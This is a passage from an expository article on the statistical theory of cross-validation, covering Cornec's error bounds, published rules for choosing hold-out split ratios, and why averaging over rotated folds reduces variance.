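The middle bracket is at most zero because g has the lowest training error in the class. Each outer bracket is at most the largest gap between training error and risk. Averaging over the splits bounds S − R(f*), and this is enough because F can't be lower than R(f*).

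Cornec uses a longer argument, which goes through the training error of the full-sample predictor and has to allow for four deviations of size ε instead of two. The shorter argument would reduce the constant 25 in the exponents to 9.

The gap must also stay close to its expected value, which the proof establishes with McDiarmid's inequality. By this inequality, a function of n independent examples is rarely far from its mean if no single example can change it much. In a symmetric scheme, each example is in the training set in a share 1−p of the splits. In each of those splits it changes the training error by at most 1/(n(1−p)), so it changes the average over all splits by at most 1/n. Hold-out has only one split, so a training example can change the training error by as much as 1/(n(1−p)). The training exponent therefore contains n for rotated folds but n(1−p) for hold-out.

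These steps limit how far the estimate can lie above the risk of the full-sample predictor. For the other direction, Cornec proves that in a symmetric scheme the cross-validated error of an empirical risk minimiser is never below the training error on all n examples. Take any split, and compare the full-sample predictor with the predictor learned from the training part:

1. On all n examples together, the full-sample predictor makes no more mistakes than the other, because it minimises the training error there.
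2. On the training part alone, it makes at least as many, because the other predictor minimises the error on that part.
3. So on the test part it makes no more mistakes than the other predictor.

A symmetric scheme uses every example for testing equally often. The full-sample predictor's test error, averaged over the splits, therefore equals its training error, and the cross-validated error is at least as large.

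The six examples from the beginning illustrate the lemma. The best threshold had a training error of 1/6. With the same three folds, two of the three training sets have two equally good cuts. If ties go to the cut further right, three-fold cross-validation misclassifies only 2, so its estimate is 1/6. If ties go to the cut just below 2, it also misclassifies 4 and 5, so its estimate is 1/2. Neither estimate is below 1/6, but the estimate from a single hold-out split can be. For example, testing only on 4 and 10 with the right-hand cut gives an error of zero.

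Because of the lemma, the estimate can be too low only if the training error is too low, and uniform convergence limits how far too low the training error can be. This direction of the bound doesn't depend on the size of the test set. But the lemma requires exact minimisation of the training error. Logistic regression minimises a different loss, so its cross-validated 0–1 error can fall below its 0–1 training error.

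### Why leave-one-out still converges

In leave-one-out, np = 1, so the Hoeffding expression exp(−2ε²/25) is at least 0.92 however many examples there are. If it were the only expression inside M, the theorem would give no useful bound for leave-one-out.

The other expression follows from the lemma and the fact that T − S has mean zero. Since T is at least the training error, and the training error is unlikely to be far below the risk, T − S is rarely very negative. Because its mean is zero, it can't often be very positive either. For example, if T − S never fell below −0.01, its positive part would average at most 0.01, and by Markov's inequality it could reach 0.1 at most 10% of the time.

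This argument needs only a large training set. It shows that the leave-one-out estimate is consistent, meaning that the probability that it differs from F by more than any given ε goes to zero as n grows with d fixed. The same holds for V-fold cross-validation with any number of folds. A large training set is not enough for hold-out, because the estimated error from a single test example is always 0 or 1 under the 0–1 loss, however well the classifier was trained.

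The guarantee is weak, though, because the expression falls only like 1/√n, apart from the logarithm, so halving the failure probability takes about four times as much data. This is a polynomial tail, whereas the Hoeffding expression has an exponential one. For d = 10, a deviation of 0.05 and 95% confidence, leave-one-out would need about 11 billion examples by this theorem. The slow tail partly reflects how leave-one-out actually behaves, since a rule that always predicts the majority label can produce rare but very large leave-one-out errors.

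### From probabilities to an expected error

Summing the probabilities over all values of ε turns the theorem into a bound on the expected size of the error. Cornec's Corollary 4.2 states that, for symmetric schemes,

E|T − F| ≤ 10·√(d·(ln(2n(1−p)+1)+4)/(n(1−p))) + 5·√(2/(np))

The bound is of order √(d·log n/(n(1−p))) + √(1/(np)), with one term for each of the two errors. Cornec notes that the upper bounds for hold-out and V-fold cross-validation are the same in terms of expected error.

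A more direct derivation gives smaller constants. The test error in one split has a variance of at most 1/(4np), so its expected distance from the risk is at most 1/(2√(np)), and averaging over splits can't increase this. For the substitution error, both S and F are at least R(f*). The distance between them is therefore at most the sum of their excesses over R(f*), and the expected excess after m examples is at most the expected largest gap. The last bracket of the decomposition above drops out because f* doesn't depend on the data, so its training error is right on average. For the 0–1 loss, this gives

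E|T − F| ≤ √(2d·ln(2n(1−p)+1)/(n(1−p))) + √(2d·ln(2n+1)/n) + 1/(2√(np))

This holds for hold-out as well, since no step requires symmetry.

When test sets are very small, the term 1/(2√(np)) is useless, and we need the mean-zero argument instead. Cornec's bound for this case has an extra logarithmic factor and is still above 1 at n = 100,000 with d = 10. The factor comes from summing a tail that falls like 1/ε. We can avoid it because the expected size of a mean-zero variable is twice the expected size of its negative part. The bound for leave-one-out at n = 100,000 is then about 0.3.

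### What the guarantee rules out

Kearns and Ron (1997), in *Algorithmic Stability and Sanity-Check Bounds for Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation*, introduced the term "sanity-check bound" for a proof that the cross-validated estimate is not much worse than the training error in the worst case. Cornec's results are of this type, according to the abstract of the thesis that contains them, *Probability bounds for the cross-validation estimate* (Cornec, 2009).

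These guarantees can't be stronger because the proof bounds the cross-validated error through the gap between training error and risk, so it has to allow for the worst case of that gap. Applied to the training error itself, the same argument is shorter and gives a better bound. With 1,000 examples and d = 10, the training error of an empirical risk minimiser is within about 0.40 of its risk on average, while the direct bound for five-fold cross-validation is 0.86, so a user who relied only on the guarantees would skip cross-validation and report the training error.

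An upper bound on an error may be far above the error itself. In the two made-up learning curves used earlier, the excess risk at 1,000 examples was 0.005 and 0.055, whereas the VC bound is 0.39. The bound has to hold for every distribution, including ones that make learning with nine features much harder than usual.

Part of this looseness is unavoidable. Nachum and colleagues recall the classical result that, for the worst distribution, the gap between training error and risk is of order √(d/n), which is 0.1 for d = 10 and n = 1,000. The rest of the looseness comes from the logarithms and constants in the proofs.

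Aghbalou, Bertail and colleagues (2022), in *Cross-validation for Extreme Value Analysis*, knew of no other finite-sample bounds on the error of V-fold risk estimates. These bounds prove consistency, which is a minimum requirement for using the method, but the paper stresses that they don't prove cross-validation is better than a single hold-out split or the training error. Stronger results exist for special settings such as density estimation and lasso regression. The general problem was open, and *Weak Signals and Heavy Tails* (2025) still describes it as open when no further assumptions are allowed.

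Aghbalou and colleagues also extended the bounds to a classifier's risk in a rare region, such as the most extreme 1% of inputs. Dividing an ordinary bound of order 1/√n by the region's probability α gives 1/(α√n), which is about 0.32 for 100,000 examples and α = 0.01. Their proof uses the low variance of rare events to get a bound of order 1/√(nα), or about 0.03 before constants. This is the same order as an ordinary bound for a sample of only the 1,000 extreme examples.

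### The cube-root rule

The expected-error bound has the form a·(1−p)^(−1/2) + b·p^(−1/2) if we treat the slowly changing logarithm as a constant and leave out anything that doesn't depend on p. Here a grows with the complexity of the class, and b measures the noise of the test set. Setting the derivative to zero gives

a·(1−p)^(−3/2) = b·p^(−3/2)

and therefore

p* = 1/(1 + (a/b)^(2/3))

The best ratio of test to training examples, p*/(1−p*), is (b/a)^(2/3). Since a is proportional to √d, where d is the VC dimension, this ratio falls like d^(−1/3), so making d eight times larger halves it. For large d, p* also falls like d^(−1/3). A more flexible class needs more of the data for training because its excess risk may be larger, while the noise of the test set doesn't depend on d.

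The sample size n cancels out of a/b, apart from the logarithm. This agrees with the earlier calculation for learning curves with exponent 1/2, where the best share stayed constant as n grew. The VC bound assumes such a curve, with an excess risk of order √(d/t) after t training examples.

The bound includes the whole excess risk at n(1−p), not only the bias. This makes the bound larger but doesn't change p*, because the excess risk at n(1−p) exceeds the bias by the excess risk at n, which doesn't depend on p.

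Cornec derives the rule from a refined version of the bound, Corollary 4.5, in which a technique called chaining replaces the logarithm with an unspecified constant c:

E|T − F| ≤ c·√(d/(n(1−p))) + 2·√(6/(np))

Here a = c√d and b = 2√6, so (a/b)² = c²d/24 and

p* = 1/(1 + (c²d/24)^(1/3))

The paper gives 2√6, or about 4.9, instead of 24, apparently from using b in place of b². Since c is unknown, Cornec suggests replacing c²d with d·(ln(2n)+4). The resulting "computable rule" contains the same error.

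Other constants in the paper also disagree with one another:

| Place in the paper | In print | What the proof gives |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction, exponent for the test set | npε²/2 | 2npε²/25 |
| Introduction and Theorem 4.5, logarithm | ln(2(1−p)+1) | ln(2n(1−p)+1) |
| Proposition 4.3, factor in the polynomial term | 1/(16ε) | 16/ε |
| Theorem 4.10, exponent for the training set | 2n(1−p)ε²/25 | n(1−p)ε²/25 |
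| Splitting rule after Corollary 4.5 | 2√6 | 24 |

None of these slips changes the order of the bounds. But the hold-out requirement of 4 million examples becomes about 8 million with the corrected exponent, and the recommended share depends heavily on the constants. For n = 1,000, with the logarithm held at ln(2n), the different versions give these values of p*:

| Constants | d = 1 | d = 10 | d = 100 |
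|---|---|---|---|
| Computable rule, corrected | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| Computable rule, as printed | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Corollary 4.2 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Direct derivation | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.05 |

Letting the logarithm vary with p raises the last two values for d = 10 by about 0.01. In the running example, the same theory therefore gives test fractions from 11% to 37%. The smallest fractions come from the direct derivation, which has the best proved constants, but they aren't necessarily the best choice. That derivation tightens the noise term more than the training term, which shifts the balance towards training, and its bound still greatly overstates the excess risk.

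The size of the bound at its own minimum shows how little weight the recommended share can bear:

| Expression, with d = 10 | n = 1,000 | n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Behind the computable rule | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Corollary 4.2 | 4.2 | 0.49 |
| Direct derivation | 0.85 | 0.11 |

An average error of 0.68 would be nearly useless, since the loss lies between 0 and 1. Even this figure isn't proved, because it depends on Cornec's substitute for the constant c. The proved bound in Corollary 4.2 is above 1, so it rules out no possible error. The RMS error of a single split with p between 0.3 and 0.4 was about 0.02 on both made-up curves. At 100,000 examples, the direct bound of 0.11 is informative, but a user with that much data can get far more precision from Hoeffding's inequality and a large test set.

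Cornec also minimises the probability bound at 95% confidence, and suggests a p of about 10%, or ten folds, for 1,000 to 10,000 examples and a small VC dimension. Ten folds may well be a good choice, but the intervals behind this suggestion are so wide that they are hardly evidence for it. Even for d = 1, the paper's bound for large test samples (Corollary 4.1) guarantees only ±0.97 at n = 1,000 and ±0.35 at n = 10,000 when p is 0.1.

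The direction of the rule is more reliable, because every version of the constants gives a smaller test share for a larger d. The exponent −1/3 is also the same in every version, but it depends on the excess risk shrinking like √(d/t). If the excess risk shrinks like d/t instead, as on the fast curve, the same calculation gives a share that rises with n and, once the share is small, falls like d^(−2/3). A user who moves from 9 features to 90 therefore has reason to withhold a smaller share, but needs a measured learning curve to determine how much smaller.

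## Rules for setting the ratio of a single split

Most people who make a single split withhold 20% or 30% of the data by convention rather than calculating the best share. Several papers offer a formula or a tested rule of thumb, but their recommended test shares range from 4% to 64% for about 1,000 examples and a linear model with 8 or 9 features. The rules disagree mainly because they minimise different quantities, so a user needs to know what a rule minimises before adopting its ratio.

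### Where 80/20 and 70/30 come from

*Optimal Ratio for Data Splitting* (Joseph, 2022) traces the 80/20 split to the Pareto principle, the observation that a fifth of the causes often produce four fifths of the effects. That principle has no bearing on how accurately a test set measures risk. *PhotoRaptor* (2016), a paper on software for estimating galaxy redshifts, credits the split to Kearns's 1996 work on choosing between models and calls it an empirical rule of thumb that is valid only for a sufficiently large data set.

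The origin of the 70/30 split is harder to trace. Joseph lists it among commonly used ratios, and Afendras and Markatou (2015), in *Optimality of Training/Test Size and Resampling Effectiveness of Cross-Validation Estimators*, describe using 70% to 80% of the data for training as the usual recommendation, but neither paper gives an origin.

Both conventions are harmless if the test set is large enough for the precision the user needs and the learning curve is nearly flat at the reduced training size. Both conditions usually hold with a million examples. Even on the earlier slow learning curve, withholding 20% of them raises the expected risk by only 0.0002, and the standard error of the test error is 0.0007. With 1,000 examples and a risk near 0.155, an 80/20 split estimates the risk to within about ±0.05 (two standard errors), which may be precise enough.

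With small data sets, the result can depend heavily on the random split. In the 18-case test set of Baygin and colleagues, three positive cases are expected. One random split might put only one positive in the test set and give 17 correct predictions out of 18, or 94.4% accuracy, which is very weak evidence that the classifier can detect positives. Another might give 14 out of 18, or 77.8%. Stratified splitting, which keeps the class proportions similar in the training and test sets, makes the number of positives vary less, but 18 cases are still too few. Baygin and colleagues therefore ask authors to report absolute counts along with percentages.

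### Rules that reward a low test error

Joseph recommends a training-to-test ratio of √k to 1, where k is the number of parameters in a linear regression that fits the data well. This ratio minimises E(T²), the squared mean of the test error T plus its variance. The rule assumes squared loss, a correct linear model and noise with constant variance σ².

Estimating k coefficients from n(1−p) examples raises the expected test error from σ² to about σ²(1 + k/(n(1−p))). Squaring this roughly doubles the added term. The variance of the test error is about 2σ⁴/(np), because squared Gaussian noise has variance 2σ⁴. For large n, this gives

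E(T²) ≈ σ⁴·[1 + 2k/(n(1−p)) + 2/(np)]

Setting the derivative to zero gives k/(1−p)² = 1/p², and therefore

p* = 1/(1 + √k)

The test share given by the formula does not depend on the sample size. The linear model in the running example has nine weights and an intercept, so k = 10 and the test share is 0.24. The share would be 0.5 with one parameter and 0.1 with 81. Joseph checked the formula with 10,000 simulated splits for models with one, four and nine parameters, and the minimum was close to the predicted share each time.

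However, E(T²) doesn't measure how far the test error is from the risk the user wants to know. It penalises withholding data even if the user later retrains on everything, as Joseph recommends. For that user, the bias at p = 0.24 is only about 0.003σ², while the standard error is 0.09σ², so a larger test set would make the estimate more accurate. The criterion makes more sense for someone who keeps the hold-out predictor and wants it to predict well. It is also so flat that, with k = 10 and n = 1,000, any test share from 0.1 to 0.5 gives a value of E(T²) within 1% of the minimum.

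To find k, Joseph suggests adding squares and products of the features, then selecting a regression model on the full data with a criterion such as AIC, which balances fit against the number of parameters. On a concrete-strength data set, this selected a model with 41 parameters, which gave a test share of 0.135. Joseph rounded this down to 0.1 in case the model still lacked some terms. Selecting the model on the full data uses the labels of examples that later go into the test set. This probably does little harm when it only sets the split ratio, but a user who also trained on the selected features would get an overly optimistic test error.

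McAlinn and Takanashi also count a low error as a benefit. They minimise the expected loss plus its variance, where the loss is the squared prediction error minus the squared noise in the label. Suppose a prediction is off by δ from the true regression function and the label contains noise ε. The loss is then

(δ − ε)² − ε² = δ² − 2δε

Once the model and the test features are fixed, only the second term is random, so the variance of the average loss over np test examples is 4σ²/(np) times the average of δ².

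McAlinn and Takanashi prove this for symmetric noise, and give an upper bound with 16 in place of 4 for asymmetric noise. The larger constant seems unnecessary, because the variances of independent terms with mean zero add up whether or not the noise is symmetric.

They tested the bound on simulated data with 1,000 examples and 10 features, three of which affected the outcome. The noise was Gaussian, Gaussian with unequal variances, or skewed. For test sets of 10 to 400 examples, they redrew the noise and the split 1,000 times and fitted the model by least squares. The bound was almost exact for the two symmetric kinds of noise and within a factor of three for the skewed kind.

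But this is the variance of a quantity that users can't compute, because the noise in real labels is unknown. For a correct linear model with 10 parameters and an 800/200 split, the ordinary test error has about 40 times as much variance. The criterion also adds a loss to its variance, which is in squared units, so changing the outcome's units changes the best split.

The user also has to supply the noise level σ². McAlinn and Takanashi's closest case to the running example is the same concrete data, with 1,030 examples and 8 features:

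| Assumed σ² | Best test set, linear model | Best test set, random forest |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 44 (4%) | 17 (2%) |
| 0.1 | 114 (11%) | 34 (3%) |
| 1 | 299 (29%) | 69 (7%) |

They argue that every choice of split implicitly assumes some noise level, and that their method makes this assumption explicit. For the linear model on these data, holding out a fifth of the data for testing corresponds to σ² of about 0.41. This interpretation holds only if one accepts the criterion, but the table does show that a random forest needs a larger share of the data for training than a linear model does.

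### Minimising the variance alone

Afendras and Markatou study Monte Carlo cross-validation. If J is the number of random splits, W the variance of the test error in one split and C the covariance between two splits, then

Var(average) = C + (W − C)/J

In their simulations, C hardly depended on the split ratio, so they chose the training size that minimises W. They left out the bias because, according to Burman's earlier work, a correction can remove most of it with little effect on the variance.

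For a broad class of loss functions, they find that the best training set is half the data, whatever the distribution. The same holds for linear regression with squared loss. Logistic regression has no closed formula, so they search over training sizes numerically. In an example close to the running one, they predicted high blood pressure from age, sex, race, weight and height in a sample of 1,000 adults from a US health survey. The variance was lowest with 500 people for training and 500 for testing.

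This result depends on considering only training sets with at least half the data. In linear regression, the variance keeps falling as the training set shrinks below half. With 10 parameters and 1,000 examples, Joseph's variance formula gives the lowest variance at about 240 training examples. One half is therefore the lower limit of the allowed range, and without that limit the best test set would be much larger.

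Losses can also be constructed for which the best training share is well above one half, reaching 80% to 89% for some distributions. With these losses, the expected loss changes in proportion to small changes in the predictor, so an unstable predictor adds much more variance.

In a simulated regression with 200 examples and four features, withholding 20% of the data for testing instead of 50% multiplied the variance of the estimate from a single split by 2.4. Averaging over 15 splits reduced the increase to 17%, and with unlimited splits it vanished. So the ratio affects the variance much less when the user averages many splits.

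### Estimating the accuracy of the retrained classifier

Dobbin and Simon (2011), in *Optimally splitting cases for training and testing high dimensional classifiers*, use the target that matters to someone who retrains, the accuracy of the full-sample classifier. They minimise the mean squared error of the hold-out estimate, which they divide into three parts:

- the squared bias from training on fewer examples;
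- the binomial variance of the test set;
- the variance in true accuracy between classifiers trained on different subsets.

The last part was usually small in their simulations. The earlier learning-curve calculation included only the first two.

Dobbin and Simon simulated gene-expression data for 50, 100 or 200 patients in two classes, and varied how many genes differed between the classes and by how much. They selected genes by t-tests and combined them in a linear classifier. With 200 patients and 50 informative genes, each differing by half a standard deviation, a classifier trained on the full sample was 86% accurate, and the best training set had 170 patients. With only one such gene, the accuracy was 52% and the best training set had 10 patients. The classifier could learn almost nothing from one such gene, so the other patients were more useful for testing. When the classes were very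 easy to separate, a wide range of splits worked about equally well.

They then compared the two common rules in their field, training on half or on two thirds of the data. Two thirds was somewhat more robust, and came close to the optimum when there were at least 100 patients and the full-sample accuracy was above 85%. Below 60% accuracy, one half was better. On five real data sets, the results were more mixed:

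| Data set | Patients | Full-sample accuracy | Best training share | Extra RMS error, two thirds | Extra RMS error, one half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenwald | 240 | 0.96 | 63% | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Boer | 152 | 0.98 | 53% | 0.004 | 0.0002 |
| Golub | 72 | 0.95 | 56% | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| Sun | 131 | 0.83 | 31% | 0.022 | 0.008 |
| van't Veer | 117 | 0.78 | 26% | 0.004 | 0.001 |

Training on one half of the cases did better than training on two-thirds in three of the five datasets, and its largest loss was smaller. In the Sun data, accuracy stopped improving after about 40 training patients, so the two-thirds rule put patients in the training set who would have been more useful for testing.

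For the running example, the two-thirds rule gives a test share of 0.33. But the assumed accuracy of 84.5% is just below the range where Dobbin and Simon recommend the rule, and their simulations used far more features and at most 200 patients. They generally prefer to estimate the best split from the data. Their method trains classifiers on 1,000 random splits at each of many training sizes, smooths the error curve to get the bias, and estimates the two variances by bootstrap. They used a flexible smooth curve, forced to decrease where necessary, because the power-law learning curve they tried first often fitted poorly.

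They advise against a single split for samples as small as 50. The best split at that size was typically 40 cases for training and 10 for testing, and with 10 test cases, even 10 correct predictions give a 95% confidence interval for accuracy of 69% to 100%.

### Splits that help to build an estimate

Some methods use the withheld data in the estimate itself. *Optimal Data Splitting for Holdout Cross-Validation in Large Covariance Matrix Estimation* (Lamrani, Bongiorno and Potters, 2025) studies one that estimates the covariance matrix of D variables from n observations. The method finds the directions in which the data vary from the training part, then measures the variance along each direction on the test part. Measuring those variances on the training part would distort them, because the directions were fitted to the same data.

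The target is the true covariance matrix, and the error is the squared difference between the entries of the two matrices. Lamrani and colleagues assume Gaussian data and a true matrix drawn from a particular random family, the white inverse Wishart distribution. For large D, the best test share p then satisfies

1/p ≈ a·√D / √(2(a+q)(a+a²+q))

Here q = D/n, and a measures how much the true variances differ between directions. If a and q stay fixed, the ratio of training to test data grows like √D. With a = 1 and q = 0.5, a more exact formula gives a test set of 23% of the data for 100 variables and 12% for 400.

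If the true variances are nearly equal, there is little to learn about the directions, so the test set should be larger. For 750 variables, 1,000 observations and a = 0.06, the formula assigns two thirds of the data to testing. Dobbin and Simon's nearly inseparable classes led to a large test set for the same reason. *Holdout cross-validation for large non-Gaussian covariance matrix estimation using Weingarten calculus* (2025) finds the same square-root growth without assuming Gaussian data. The minimum is shallow for Gaussian data and sharper for data with larger fourth moments, such as heavy-tailed data.

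Split conformal prediction trains a predictor on one part of the data and uses the other to set the width of its prediction intervals. *On Optimal Data Splitting for Split Conformal Prediction* (2026) looks for the split that gives the shortest intervals with the required coverage, and finds that an equal split is not generally best. The best ratio depends on the learning algorithm, and for very large data sets the paper estimates it from smaller subsamples.

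Neither the covariance rule nor the conformal one gives an answer for the running example, where the test set only measures the classifier's risk.

### Why the rules disagree

The next table shows the effect of the target by applying the different criteria to the same problem: linear regression with squared loss, 1,000 examples, nine or ten parameters and a correct model.

| Quantity to minimise | Best test share |
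|---|---|
| Expected loss without noise, plus its variance, with σ² = 1 (McAlinn and Takanashi) | 0.06 |
| Squared mean plus variance of the test error (Joseph) | 0.24 |
| Variance, with at least half the data for training (Afendras and Markatou) | 0.50 |
| Squared distance from the noise variance σ² (Dubbs) | 0.64 |
| Squared distance from the full-sample risk (the target of Dobbin and Simon) | about 0.70 |
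| Variance, with no restriction | about 0.76 |

The best test set ranges from about 60 examples to 760, although the learning curve, loss and data are the same in every row. The two criteria that favor a low error give the smallest test sets because they directly penalize any loss of accuracy in training. The others measure only the error of the estimate, and they give larger test sets because the bias is small in this problem.

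The best test share also depends on the assumed learning curve. With 0–1 loss and the full-sample risk as the target, it was 0.58 and about 1/3 for the two made-up curves from earlier. The cube-root rule from the VC bounds assumes the slowest learning that the class allows, and it gave test shares from 0.11 to 0.37, depending on the constants. The loss function matters because it determines how noisy the test-set estimate is and how strongly changes in the predictor affect the result.

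### Choosing the split for a particular problem

Instead of adopting a published ratio, the user can calculate one for the problem at hand:

1. **Fix the target.** This is the full-sample risk for someone who retrains, and the hold-out classifier's own risk for someone who keeps it.
2. **Fix the precision.** For ±0.05 at 95% confidence and a risk near 0.155, the test set needs about 200 examples. A user who keeps the hold-out classifier can stop here and withhold 200, since a larger test set would only make the classifier worse.
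3. **Fit a rough learning curve.** Use repeated measurements at several training sizes, as described earlier. If a power law fits badly, use a smooth falling curve, as Dobbin and Simon did.
4. **Compute the total error.** Calculate the RMS error for each p on a grid, as in the earlier table for the two made-up curves.
5. **Check how flat the minimum is.** Find the range of p for which the total error is within, say, 10% of its lowest value, and repeat this for other curves that fit about equally well.

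On the fast curve, every test share from about 0.41 to 0.70 gives an RMS error within 10% of the lowest. On the slow curve, the range is about 0.21 to 0.45. A user who can't tell which curve applies could therefore withhold between 410 and 450 of the 1,000 examples for testing, then retrain on all 1,000.

If the user needs ±0.03 instead, the test set must have about 560 examples. On the slow curve, training on the remaining 440 gives a bias of 0.028, which is nearly as large as the margin itself. The user then needs more data or a method that uses each example for both training and testing.

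## Why averaging over rotated folds reduces variance

A single split of 1,000 examples that uses 900 for training leaves only 100 for testing. Ten-fold cross-validation also trains each classifier on 900 examples, but its ten test folds together cover all 1,000. If the ten test errors were uncorrelated, their average would be about as precise as the error measured in one test on 1,000 fresh examples. The actual reduction in variance depends on the learning rule, and for a few artificial rules rotating the folds doesn't reduce variance at all.

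### The variance of an average

Let T₁, …, T_V be the test errors on the V folds, so that the estimate T is their average. The variance of a sum is the sum of the V variances plus the covariances of all V(V−1) ordered pairs. If the learning rule ignores the order of the examples, every fold has the same variance and every pair has the same covariance. Dividing by V² gives

Var(T) = (1/V)·Var(T₁) + (1 − 1/V)·Cov(T₁, T₂)

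If the covariance between two folds' estimates is zero, averaging divides the variance by V. The covariance can't exceed the variance of one fold's estimate, and if it equals that variance, the other V − 1 fits don't reduce the variance at all. The covariance can be negative, but it is at least −Var(T₁)/(V−1) because the variance of the average, Var(T), can't be below zero.

Each fold has n/V test examples, so Var(T₁) is about s²V/n, where s² is again the variance of the loss on one example. This leaves out the differences in risk between classifiers trained on different data. If ρ is the correlation between two folds' test errors, the formula becomes

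Var(T) ≈ (s²/n)·[1 + (V−1)ρ]

The factor s²/n is the variance of an error estimate from n fresh test examples. The V-fold cross-validation estimate has exactly this variance when the learning rule ignores its training data and always returns the same predictor, because the folds together then test that predictor once on each of the n examples.

### Ten folds on the two learning curves

On the fast curve, 0.15 + 5/t, training on 900 examples gives a risk of 0.1556 and a bias of 0.0006. If the covariance is negligible, the standard error is √(0.1556 × 0.8444/1,000), or 0.0115, and the RMS error is also 0.0115. The RMS error was about 0.017 for the best single split, with p near 0.58, and 0.036 for a single split with p = 0.1. On the slow curve, ten folds give an RMS error of 0.012, half that of the best single split.

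These figures are the best case. The next table shows how the RMS error of ten-fold cross-validation grows with the correlation between folds.

| Correlation between folds | Fast curve | Slow curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0115 | 0.0119 |
| 0.05 | 0.0138 | 0.0142 |
| 0.1 | 0.0158 | 0.0162 |
| 0.2 | 0.0192 | 0.0195 |
| 0.5 | 0.0269 | 0.0272 |
| 1 | 0.0362 | 0.0366 |

Even a modest correlation between folds matters, because with ten folds the variance of the average includes a covariance term for each of the 90 ordered pairs. On the fast curve, ten folds lose their advantage over the best single split once the correlation reaches about 0.13. On the slow curve, where a large test set is a greater disadvantage, they keep that advantage until the correlation reaches about 0.36.

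### Where the covariance comes from

The test errors on two folds need not be strongly correlated, even though with ten folds any two training sets share 800 of their 900 examples. If both classifiers had trained on only the shared 800 examples, they would be the same classifier, and given that classifier, its errors on the two disjoint test folds would be independent. The covariance between the two test errors would then equal the variance of the classifier's risk from one training set to another, which is usually small for a stable rule.

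The rest of the covariance arises because each fold has two roles. Fold 1 tests one classifier and helps to train the classifier that the user tests on fold 2, while fold 2 does the reverse. In their 2026 paper, Nachum and colleagues isolate this effect for rules whose test error on a fold has the form

T₁ = μ + φ(test fold)·ψ(training folds)

where μ is the expected test error and φ has mean zero. For such rules, the covariance between two folds can be calculated in three steps:

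1. Fix the data that the two training sets share.
2. Add one more fold to the shared data, and calculate the covariance between φ of that fold and ψ of the enlarged training set.
3. Square the result and average it over the shared data.

If adding 100 examples to 800 hardly changes the classifier, the covariance is close to zero.

The variance formula describes how T scatters around its own mean. Someone who retrains also has to count the substitution error, S − F. Nachum, Urbanke and Weinberger (2025), in *The Structure of Cross-Validation Error*, derive

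E(T − F)² = E(S − F)² + s²/n + (1 − 1/V)·Cov(T₁, T₂) + corrections

The corrections are small if the risk varies little between training sets. Rotating the folds can reduce the second term to s²/n for any rule. The first and third terms depend on how removing or exchanging a fold affects the rule.

### Random splits and repeated testing

Afendras and Markatou's formula for Monte Carlo cross-validation is the same, with the number of random splits J in place of V, but its test sets overlap. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* quotes a common approximation in which the covariance between two splits is p times the variance of one split, where p is the average share of a test set that another split also tests. The variance of the average is then p + (1−p)/J times the variance of one split. With p = 0.2, averaging five random splits leaves 36% of that variance, while averaging five folds with uncorrelated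 errors leaves 20%. The folds reduce variance more for the same number of fits because they test every example exactly once. O'Connell and Speiser also identify this form of balance in their variance identity.

By this approximation, even unlimited random splits can't reduce the variance below 20% of its single-split value, which is equivalent to having a test set five times as large. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* measured the actual gain in simulated regressions with 1,000 training examples and p = 0.2. After 200 splits, the gain was equivalent to a test set 4.8 times as large for ridge regression and 4.9 times as large for an ensemble of randomised trees, close to the predicted limit. But it was equivalent to a test set about 10 times as large for a small neural network and 15 times as large for ridge regression on randomly generated features.

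The approximation fails for these last two because it treats a second test of the same example as worthless. When a rule is unstable, two predictors make different mistakes on an example, so testing it again with another predictor adds information. The paper gives the approximate gain as

J/(1 + (J−1)·p·r)

where r is the correlation between two predictors' losses on the same example. With r = 1 and 200 splits, this is 4.9. A gain of 15 corresponds to an r of about 0.3.

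For neural networks classifying real tissue images or user reviews of businesses, the gain reached about 11 after 20 splits. Repeated V-fold cross-validation and random splits gave comparable results. All these gains concern only the measurement error T − S, because the experiment subtracts each predictor's own risk. Retraining a network several times on one fixed split, a common practice in deep learning, does not replace repeated splitting, because it averages out the randomness of training but not the randomness of which examples landed in the test set.

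### A guarantee for any learning rule

The covariance is hard to bound in general, but one guarantee needs no knowledge of it. Blum, Kalai and Langford (1999), in *Beating the Hold-Out*, compare V-fold cross-validation with a single test on n/V examples. Let Dᵢ be the test error on fold i minus the risk of the predictor tested there, so that T − S is the average of the Dᵢ. For any r ≥ 1, the function |x|^r is convex, and Jensen's inequality gives

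|T − S|^r ≤ (|D₁|^r + … + |D_V|^r)/V

All the Dᵢ have the same distribution, so the expected value of the right-hand side is E|D₁|^r, the value for a single hold-out split. Every absolute moment of order at least 1 is therefore no larger for V folds than for one, however strongly the folds depend on one another. For r = 2, averaging over the folds can't increase the RMS measurement error.

The comparison uses moments because averaging doesn't improve every measure of error. Blum and colleagues give the example of a coin that lands heads 1% of the time. An estimate of the heads probability from one flip is off by more than 0.05 only if that flip is heads, which has probability 1%. An estimate from ten flips is off by more than 0.05 if any of them is heads, which has probability nearly 10%. The ten-flip estimate makes such errors more often, but they are usually 0.09 rather than 0.99.

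For V strictly between 2 and n and moments of order at least 2, the inequality is strict. The proof assumes that there are finitely many possible examples, that the rule ignores their order, and that the hold-out estimate is not always perfect. It runs by contradiction:

1. The function |x|^r is now strictly convex, so equality would require D₁ = D₂ = … = D_V on every data set.
2. Swap one example of fold 1 with one of fold 2. The predictor tested on fold 3 has the same training set as before, so D₃ doesn't change. By step 1, D₁ doesn't change either.
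3. Compare this for two data sets that differ only in another test example in fold 1, which is x in one and y in the other. It follows that the difference between the predictor's errors on x and y stays the same when one training example changes, and therefore for every training set.
4. Now fill fold 1 with copies of x and fold 2 with copies of y. Since D₁ = D₂, the errors on x and y must be equal. Every predictor then has the same error on all examples, so every test error equals the risk, which contradicts the assumption.

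Step 2 needs a third fold, and step 3 needs at least two examples in a fold, so the theorem excludes V = 2 and V = n. The theorem doesn't give the size of the improvement. Blum and colleagues left that to future work, noting only that the improvement should be substantial when the Dᵢ are far from perfectly correlated, for example when the rule is stable.

They also proved the Hoeffding bound on T − S that Cornec's proof uses. The bound is the same for V folds as for a single test set of n/V examples. For ten folds and 1,000 examples, it is ±0.136 at 95% confidence, compared with ±0.043 for 1,000 independent test examples.

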